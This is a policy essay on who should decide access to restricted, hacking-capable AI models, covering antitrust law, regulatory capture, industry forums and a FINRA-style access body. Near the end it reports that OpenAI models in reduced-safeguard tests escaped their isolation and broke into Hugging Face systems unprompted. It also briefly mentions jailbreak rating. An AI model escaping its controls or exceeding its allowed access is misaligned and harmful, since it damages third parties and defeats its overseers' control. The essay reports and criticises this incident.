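The largest study of shared bodies that police companies is MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). MSI Integrity, which grew out of a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, spent ten years examining 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives that set international standards for products such as coffee, palm oil and clothing. Its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules. They concluded that the initiatives were useful for learning and building trust but had failed to hold companies to account or protect people from abuse.

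Of the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98 per cent included both industry and civil society, but only 13 per cent included the people the standards were meant to protect, such as farm workers, and none gave them a majority. Charities had to represent these people, but they often had less money than the companies and usually needed company votes to change anything. Delays exhausted the charities further, and several left.

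Enforcement was weak too. Of 18 initiatives with power to discipline members, 11 published a list of those they had suspended or expelled. Almost a third of all the initiatives had no complaints procedure of their own, and only seven of the 27 that had one disclosed the outcomes of specific complaints. Most did not require unannounced inspections.

These findings are stronger evidence about how the initiatives were designed than about what they achieved. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effect on the people concerned. MSI Integrity also had no matched group of industries without an initiative, so it could not show what would have happened otherwise. By the time it published, it had begun to promote companies owned by workers and communities, which gave it an interest in finding that multi-stakeholder initiatives had failed.

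Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a reply by Bennett Freeman, who had helped to create or run four such initiatives. Freeman argued that they were meant to supplement governments, not replace them, and that it is hard to prove that abuses were prevented. He conceded serious flaws, including that trade unions had no part in governing one of the four, the Fair Labor Association. He too wanted law and regulation alongside the initiatives, so his defence leaves the main finding largely intact.

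An access body might enforce its rulings better than the initiatives did. They could withhold little from a company except the good reputation that came with membership, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave. A body that controlled a restricted model could suspend access that members badly wanted, but this power would also make the body a more attractive target for capture.

### When rivals control the entrance

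A consortium that decides who gets a valuable input is also subject to antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer acting alone may usually choose its customers, but when competitors choose together, their choice is an agreement. Moving decisions about access from one company to a consortium can therefore increase the legal risk, even if the decisions become fairer.

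*Associated Press v. United States* (1945) concerned a cooperative whose members published more than 1,200 newspapers and could not share its news with outsiders. An applicant that competed with a member needed either that member's consent or a majority vote, plus a payment of 10 per cent of everything the cooperative had charged members in its city and field since 1900 if it took the second route. The Supreme Court found these rules unlawful, although other news agencies existed. The cooperative could still restrict membership, but it could not consider whether an applicant would compete with a member, a condition that an access body could adopt almost word for word.

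In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, and refused to say why. It argued that federal securities law made it responsible for policing its members' dealings. The Supreme Court accepted that this responsibility could justify some restrictions that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, but only if the exchange gave the dealer notice, reasons and a chance to reply.

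*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) limited that protection. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that the missing hearing was not itself an antitrust violation, because no statute had given the cooperative a special role like the exchange's. Courts would condemn such an expulsion automatically only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive control of something essential to competing. Otherwise they would weigh the expulsion's harms and benefits.

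The case against an access body would therefore depend heavily on the applicant's business. A hospital does not sell security products, so it could hardly claim that the body had shut it out of a market. A security firm could make that claim if its rivals were finding flaws with a model it was not allowed to use. The body would reply that the firm could apply to another developer or use a weaker model. That reply would be fairly strong while Anthropic and OpenAI run separate programmes, but much weaker if one body controlled admission to both.

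Safety is not always a defence to an antitrust claim. The *Hydrolevel* majority noted that it was not judging a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety. But in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. A body could probably defend a requirement to protect access keys, because protecting them makes the shared service safer to offer. It would struggle to defend a rule that limited competition on the theory that competition itself was dangerous.

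### A lawsuit over slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued the companies in federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that agreeing to slow down reduces the value of what they pay for, and want to represent subscribers nationwide.

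The plaintiffs will have to show that public statements amounted to an agreement and not just a shared opinion. An access body's charter would clearly be an agreement, since it would be in writing. But a rule about who gets a dangerous model early restrains competition much less than a pact to develop models more slowly.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. The request has supporters. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial joint testing and information sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours, meaning defined activities that officials promise not to challenge. Schnabel and Crane (2026),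 in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, backed a bill to protect legitimate work on AI security. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

It is hard to measure how much collaboration antitrust law prevents. The International Center for Law & Economics points to a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 that covered only models already on sale, possibly because of antitrust concerns. But rivals also have commercial reasons not to show each other unreleased products. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a practising lawyer, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

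Opponents suspect that AI companies have another motive for seeking an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust shield, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

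A panel of antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) largely rejected a statutory antitrust exemption but welcomed official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission are also rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

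An antitrust review letter would suit an access body better than an antitrust exemption. The body's founders could submit its admission rule, voting rules and appeal procedure before it started work, and officials could object if competitors had too much control. A full exemption would remove the threat of antitrust liability that made ASME start publishing its interpretations.

### When the government is the member

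Governments can capture a body too, and expertise again makes it easier. In 2006 NIST, the US standards agency, published a standard that included four methods for generating the random numbers on which encryption depends. The National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted one of them, which relied on two fixed values. Anyone who knew a hidden relationship between those values could predict the method's output. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST dropped the method, and outside reviewers concluded in 2014 that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise.

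This closely resembles the boiler case. In both, a member used a trusted body's reputation for its own purpose, and outsiders with the skill to spot the problem could not prove intent until documents came out. The NSA's director now decides which AI models the June 2026 order covers. The agency protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it can have a use for a flaw that a hospital wants fixed. There is no evidence that this conflict has affected any decision on access. But the benchmark is secret, so outsiders would probably not find out if it had.

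Governments can also apply pressure from outside. They have one vote in five in ICANN, yet ICANN reversed its decision on the .xxx domain after the US government changed its position. An access body with a single government seat would still be exposed to this pressure, because it would be based in the US, where the Commerce Department can shut off a model by letter.

### Companies, states and shared bodies

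Companies and states can both be captured. A company's owners already direct it, so commercial interests can shape the programme without anyone capturing it. Anthropic's partners may also have influence, since some of them sell its models. An excluded applicant is partly protected because it can go to OpenAI, which has its own interests but not the same partners.

A state has duties to the public that a company lacks, and in principle courts and legislators can examine how it makes decisions. But companies reportedly lobbied the Trump administration to shorten its planned review of new models, and outsiders cannot apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture to a framework they cannot read. If the government must approve partners for both Anthropic and OpenAI, an applicant turned down for one also loses the chance to try the other.

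A state with published rules and open courts, as in organ transplants, is probably less exposed to capture than a company, but the American arrangement for AI is not clearly better than the companies' own programmes. A shared body gives self-interested members more ways to influence decisions than either a state or a company does, but it also includes their opponents. Whether that helps depends on the opponents having time, money and access to the documents.

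### Remedies with evidence behind them

| Remedy | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make the body liable for its committees | ASME changed its procedures after Hydrolevel sued | One case, and a large award could destroy a small nonprofit |
| Publish every interpretation | ASME found and corrected some errors | Some decisions must stay secret until a flaw is fixed |
| Have monitors answer to users | The best-supported of Ostrom's principles in Cox and colleagues' review | Mostly small communities sharing natural resources |
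| Allow review by outsiders | The transplant network changed its lung rule days after a patient sued | Usually takes far longer |
| Keep competitors out of individual cases | Valencia's water judges step aside when their own canal is involved | Nobody has compared similar bodies with and without the rule |
| Balance committees and disclose interests | Engineers' societies recommend it | Would not have stopped Hardin |
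| Give seats to affected people | Little, since few initiatives have tried it | A board can outvote or ignore them |

Balancing a committee and having its members disclose their interests may be one of the weakest remedies for capture, though it is the one organisations adopt most readily. ASCE (2011), the American civil engineers' society, argued that members with conflicting interests can serve ethically under these conditions. But James's colleagues presumably knew who employed him. He hid his part in writing the question, and the balance of the subcommittee made no difference because Hardin never consulted it. A rule that at least two people from unconnected organisations must sign every answer would have been more useful.

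None of this evidence covers paying participants who are now unpaid, though that is the obvious answer to attrition. Paying eight representatives $40,000 each would cost only $320,000 a year, about a third of one per cent of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered its first partners. The developers should not be the only funders, because representatives who depended on them for income would have a reason to keep quiet.

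## Today's industry forums and the proposals for an access body

The founders of an access body could build on an existing forum. Several already have members, staff and money, and many of the companies that run or use access programmes belong to at least one. The four plausible candidates serve AI developers, AI security specialists, open-source projects and banks, respectively. None has a mandate to decide who may use a restricted model.

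### The developers' forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its board has six members, one from each company, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Members' fees fund the forum, and its revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, about 3 per cent of the usage credits that Anthropic offered its first Glasswing partners.

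The forum publishes good practice, supports research and helps its members exchange information. In March 2025 they agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models' safeguards, threats to the models, and dangerous new capabilities. The forum's mandate is to share such information with governments and civil society too, but the agreement's signatories were the six companies.

A hospital or a security firm could not join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Membership* page requires proof that a company can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a commitment to safety and a willingness to contribute. The capability requirement is looser than it sounds, because the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The best open-weight models trail by six or seven months on hacking skill, so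 Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, might well meet that requirement, though its safety record would be a bigger obstacle.

The forum's most relevant work is a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it opens, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The jailbreak behind the June export ban would probably have scored low on added capability, since Anthropic reproduced its exploit with eight other models. Outsiders can comment on the scale until 21 December 2026, but the forum will decide on any changes in consultation with its members.

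The forum also has some experience choosing between applicants. It helps run a $12 million fund for AI safety research that its founding members and several philanthropists set up. An independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The forum took over and awarded the second round of grants itself, so the job returned to the companies within two years. An access body that depended on one outside contractor could also end up being run by the companies.

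Even with more money, the forum would be poorly suited to deciding who gets access. Google and Microsoft sell security products, so its board would be judging applicants that compete with its own members. American antitrust courts have treated that arrangement most harshly.

### Two forums that publish advice

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) began in July 2024 as a project of OASIS, a nonprofit that develops technical standards. Its *CoSAI Charter* (2024) describes AI security as a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines and proposes shared methods to replace it. A year later CoSAI had more than 45 partner organisations (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025). Sponsoring companies fund the work and hold most of the power on the governing board, while a committee of technical experts directs the work.

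The coalition gives its guidance away, so it has never had to turn anyone down. Its premier sponsors include Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, all of which were among Anthropic's eleven original partners. If the coalition decided who got access, organisations that missed out in April would be applying to a board that included companies chosen then.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is part of the Linux Foundation, another of the original eleven. Companies pay dues and hold most of the board seats, but the technical community also holds some, and anyone can join the working groups. OpenSSF produces free training and tools, including Scorecard, which automatically checks whether a project follows safe practices, such as having a second person review each change, and scores it out of ten.

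An access body could use Scorecard to check thousands of open-source applicants at almost no cost. It would have to interpret the scores carefully, because a project with one exhausted volunteer will score badly when nobody else reviews the changes, and that project may need help more than any other. A low score is a fair reason to withhold an exploit-writing model from the volunteer, but also a reason to scan the project's code for free.

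### The banks' warning centre

In 1998 a US presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to set up a centre for sharing warnings about attacks. Financial firms founded theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. It now has thousands of members in many countries. Members pay dues that rise with their size, and the directors come from member firms. A bank that sees a new attack can warn the others, anonymously if it prefers. A colour on each warning shows how widely recipients may share it.

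FS-ISAC is the only one of the four whose members are mainly defenders. It knows whether an applicant is a real bank, who runs its security and how it has handled confidential warnings, so it could vet banks for an access programme faster than a developer. But it could not judge whether a bank should come before a hospital, and its members would obviously favour the bank.

Delegating vetting to sector centres could also favour industries that are already well organised. Banks can afford a large centre with full-time analysts. Water utilities have a centre too, but most of its potential members are small and have little money for dues. If each sector vetted its own applicants, the banks would probably finish first and ask for the remaining places.

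The table compares the four forums with Ostrom's eight principles, as they would stand if they had to ration access to models tomorrow.

| Principle | Frontier Model Forum | Coalition for Secure AI | OpenSSF | FS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Clear for developers, no test for defenders | Loose, open to contributors | Loose, open to contributors | Clear, one industry |
| Rules that fit | Fit six very large companies | General advice | Fit open-source projects | Fit banks, with dues that rise with size |
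| Collective choice | Six companies | Mainly sponsors | Mainly paying members, some community seats | Member firms |
| Monitoring | None of model use | None of model use | None of model use | None of model use, but rules for handling warnings |
| Graduated sanctions | None for misuse of a model | None for misuse of a model | None for misuse of a model | None for misuse of a model |
| Settlement of disputes | No appeal over access | No appeal over access | No appeal over access | No appeal over access |
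| Freedom to organise | Yes, within antitrust law | Yes, within antitrust law | Yes, within antitrust law | Yes, within antitrust law |
| Nested layers | None | Workstreams under one board | Projects and working groups under one board | One of many sector centres |

The forums aren't at fault for the gaps in the middle rows, since they have had nothing to police, but the gaps matter to anyone hoping to convert a forum into an access body. The founders would have to build accountable monitoring, the best-supported principle, from scratch. The forums are also weak on collective choice, which is harder to change because the companies that already pay for a forum and control its board would have to vote to give up that control.

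### How DNA suppliers screen their customers

One industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, already sets rules on who may buy a dangerous product. Several companies that make DNA to order formed it in 2009. Their customers send a sequence as text and receive the molecule by post. Laboratories do this routinely, but an order for the sequence of a deadly virus would be alarming.

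Its members follow a common standard, the Harmonized Screening Protocol. They compare every order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If an order matches, an expert reviews it and the company asks the customer what it is for. Members keep their records for at least eight years. The consortium estimates that it covers about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity.

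Each member of the consortium applies the shared standard to its own buyers and decides whom to supply, so a buyer refused by one member can try another. This avoids many of the problems of a joint decision, such as a committee delaying orders or rivals voting on a customer. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt a common minimum for identity checks and account security in the same way, perhaps within weeks, and a bank would then fill in one set of forms instead of two.

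If members cover four-fifths of the market, they provide much less than four-fifths of the protection, because a buyer they refuse can try a non-member. Suppose a buyer with bad intentions picks suppliers at random, in proportion to their size, and members always refuse while the others always sell. The buyer's chance of success is 20 per cent on the first try and 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, within three. A buyer who knows which companies do not screen needs only one try. Screening also costs money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less.

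Governments can close part of that gap with their own spending. In 2024 the White House published a policy requiring scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, which would have given suppliers a commercial reason to do so. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace it. Machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA are a harder problem because their users may not need a supplier.

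Open-weight models do the same for hacking, but the timing differs. On the day a developer finishes a record-breaking model, the few companies at the frontier control nearly all of the capability, which is better coverage than the gene companies have ever had. Six or seven months later, anyone can download a similar model. Shared screening would therefore work well for AI at first and then fail fairly suddenly.

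A shared minimum also doesn't solve the hardest part of the problem. The gene companies have to keep out dangerous buyers, and they can serve everyone else. An AI company must also choose among safe buyers when computing power or vetting staff run short, and a screening standard doesn't cover that choice.

### Who would write the admission rule

Some people think nobody should decide who gets access. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders would gain more than attackers from open access because they outnumber them, have more computing power and control the software under attack. He also thinks serious attackers will avoid closed models, where company staff can watch and block them, and use modified open ones. That is a good argument for admitting defenders generously and relying on monitoring, but it is weaker for models that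 can build exploits unaided, because an attacker with a stolen account may need only a few hours and could finish before anyone notices.

In April, OpenAI argued against restricting strong models to a limited group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). It wanted to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt, but somebody would still have to decide which defenders to trust. By the end of June, the company was releasing GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners because the government had asked it to.

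On 2 June OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal law. It opens with the principle that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, but gives them a modest role. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would examine the most capable models before public release and recommend precautions, but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also certify private assessors, who would inspect large developers periodically.

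Under OpenAI's plan, companies could share a model with testing partners before or during the government's review, so early access would fall outside that review. OpenAI also objects to having a "single institutional gatekeeper". Its objection is about expertise, and a system with several assessors is more likely to catch errors. But applied to admissions, it would leave each developer as the gatekeeper for its own model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that OpenAI offered its full framework when Washington was looking for one, in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

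In October a second plan, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, addressed cyber defence. It proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control, and help give defenders access to advanced AI during what it calls "a defender's window". Legal duties on users would help any access programme, because members now mostly just promise the developer that they will protect their accounts.

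The same plan describes an accident at OpenAI. During internal security tests with reduced safeguards, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Access rules usually focus on misuse by customers and rely on the developer to prevent it. Here the developer's own tests harmed a company that wasn't a customer, which strengthens the case for giving people outside the industry some say over the developer too.

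Other writers want the government to lead. An essay in Lawfare compares restricted access to a quarantine, which gives defenders time that they can still waste. It calls for an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use, to rank defenders by urgency and turn models into tools they can run. In May 2025, its writers had proposed small coalitions of developers and key defenders, naming Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which were in Project Glasswing 11 months later. That was good foresight, but it may also mean that a small circle of experts tends to think of the same well-known names, whoever chooses.

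In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the company programmes important but too limited in scope, and want the administration to lead a federal scheme. Such a scheme could reach county hospitals that AI companies don't know about. It would have the same weaknesses as the present government arrangement unless it published its rules.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, mainly calls for NIST, the US standards agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners. NIST would first consult the NSA and CISA, and would base the criteria on what an organisation does. The paper also objects that the NSA's director both sets the test for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. Under its proposal, federally funded research centres would check the models instead,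 and agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

The centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they rely on the government for money, not on developers. They would therefore be independent of the companies, which is half of what outsiders want. One of the four centres that the federation names belongs to MITRE, whose government contract for the CVE catalogue came within a day of lapsing. Another, the Software Engineering Institute, helped to build Gold Eagle's reporting platform.

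Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, made a stronger proposal in September. In *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he asks Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation, a private body with legal power over its own industry. It would set rules, certify assessors and enforce standards, and the Commerce Department would be responsible for it. He notes that AI companies often pay the people who test their models and then hire them away, so he wants an independent nonprofit to distribute the companies' money. He gives the organisation no role in deciding who gets access.

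| Proposal | Who would write the admission rule | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June plan | Each developer | Nobody before release, since CAISI could only advise |
| Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt | The US administration | The administration itself |
| Federation of American Scientists | NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA | Federal agencies with clearance |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Undecided, though the new organisation would write other rules | The Commerce Department |

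### A self-regulator for access

None of these plans would let users or civil society vote on admissions. Combining the legal authority of Nguyen's organisation with the published criteria that the federation wants would come closest to a workable design. The model for such an organisation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private nonprofit that polices American stockbrokers.

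Under US law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join FINRA, and members' fees largely pay for it. FINRA drafts its own rules, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve most of them after public comment. A firm that FINRA punishes or refuses to admit can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. More of FINRA's directors come from outside the industry than from inside it.

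An access body on this pattern would require developers to join if their models exceed a set level of hacking capability and they offer early or less restricted access to them. Developers, defenders, open-source maintainers and groups representing the public would sit on the board, and developers would not hold a majority. The board would write the admission rule and the government would approve it. Sector centres such as FS-ISAC would check applicants' identity and security, and the body would rank those who passed. Developers would still run the accounts and watch for misuse.

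Vetting applicants quickly would take a large staff. Suppose 200,000 organisations apply and each application takes a reviewer eight hours, for a total of 1.6 million hours. A reviewer works about 800 hours in half a year, so the body would need 2,000 reviewers to finish within a six-month head start. At $75,000 each for six months, they would cost $150 million, which is 50 times the Frontier Model Forum's annual revenue but only 15 per cent of what OpenAI has committed to subsidised access and training.

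Sector centres would spread this work out but not reduce it much. Shorter checks for less dangerous uses would reduce it more, and Anthropic already aims to decide applications for its lowest tier within two days. The body could also adopt OpenAI's deadline. If it did not decide in time, an applicant who had passed the identity check would automatically get the lowest tier, but the tiers that allow exploit writing would stay closed until someone had reviewed the application.

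Rule-making is slower than vetting. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule, while a half-year head start lasts about 182 days. An access body would therefore have to settle its general rules between model releases and adjust only a few numbers when a new model arrives, such as how many places there are and how much weight each measure gets. Congress would have to pass the law first. The body could start earlier if developers voluntarily agreed to apply its published criteria, following the gene companies' pattern, but they could then drop any criterion they disliked.

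To decide whether to admit a water utility, an admissions panel needs to know what the utility runs, who works there and how it protects its accounts. It does not need to see the NSA's benchmark or any unrepaired flaw. The utility's details are still sensitive, because a list of understaffed utilities would be very useful to a criminal. Sector centres could hold the details and send the panel only a result, so that no single file described everyone's weaknesses. Appeals would still need a judge with access to the details. For a few applicants, such as those that supply military bases, the judge would also need a security clearance.

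**Liability.** American courts generally protect bodies like FINRA from damages suits over their regulatory decisions, because they do government work under government supervision. An access body created by statute could expect similar protection, and could then admit a small hospital without fearing ruinous damages if someone stole the hospital's access keys. The drawback is that immunity removes a reason to be careful. ASME began publishing its interpretations of the boiler code only after a lawsuit had made carelessness expensive. A body that can't be sued for damages needs a good appeals process, because appeals become the only way to keep it careful.

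Developers would also ask for protection, arguing that they had no choice about whom to serve. In its own plan, OpenAI rejects blanket exemptions from responsibility. A fair division of responsibility would hold developers accountable for their safeguards and monitoring, which they control, and excuse them only for the choice of members.

The law also limits how fast a self-regulator can expel a member. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A court might say the same about an access body. That delay would be tolerable if the developer could suspend a suspicious account within minutes under its own contract, and membership were decided later.

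A company can stop paying the Frontier Model Forum and leave, whereas a FINRA member can leave only if it gives up selling securities to the public. A statute would prevent American developers from leaving an access body, but the body could still ration only the access they chose to offer. A developer that resented the body's decisions could keep its strongest model for its own staff, or release only the public version with full safeguards.

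Congress could hardly order a company to give outsiders a dangerous model, but the government can set conditions on what it buys. Under OpenAI's June plan, federal agencies would refuse to use frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. Agencies could likewise refuse to buy from a developer that rationed access without going through the access body. How well this worked would depend on how much the developer wanted federal contracts. It would have no effect on Z.ai, whose models anyone can already download.

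A statute that gave an access body its power would not by itself stop the executive from bypassing the body. In June, Altman told OpenAI's staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" while GPT-5.6 was in preview, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The government's request came out of talks with two White House offices and was not based on any rule that customers could read. If the White House made a similar request to an access body's members, most would probably agree, whatever the board had decided.

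Congress could make that harder by requiring any official who wants to change an admission to do so in writing and give reasons, and by having the order expire after, say, 14 days unless a court or the SEC's counterpart renewed it. Export controls would need the same limits. A president who believed a model endangered the country might still act before defending the decision, and judges tend to be cautious about questioning national security claims.

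The design does least for people outside the United States. A board could reserve seats for foreign defenders, but American officials would still approve its rules. Allied governments could ask for more, perhaps a right to be heard before any order cuts off their hospitals and power companies. In exchange, they could screen their own applicants to the same standard.
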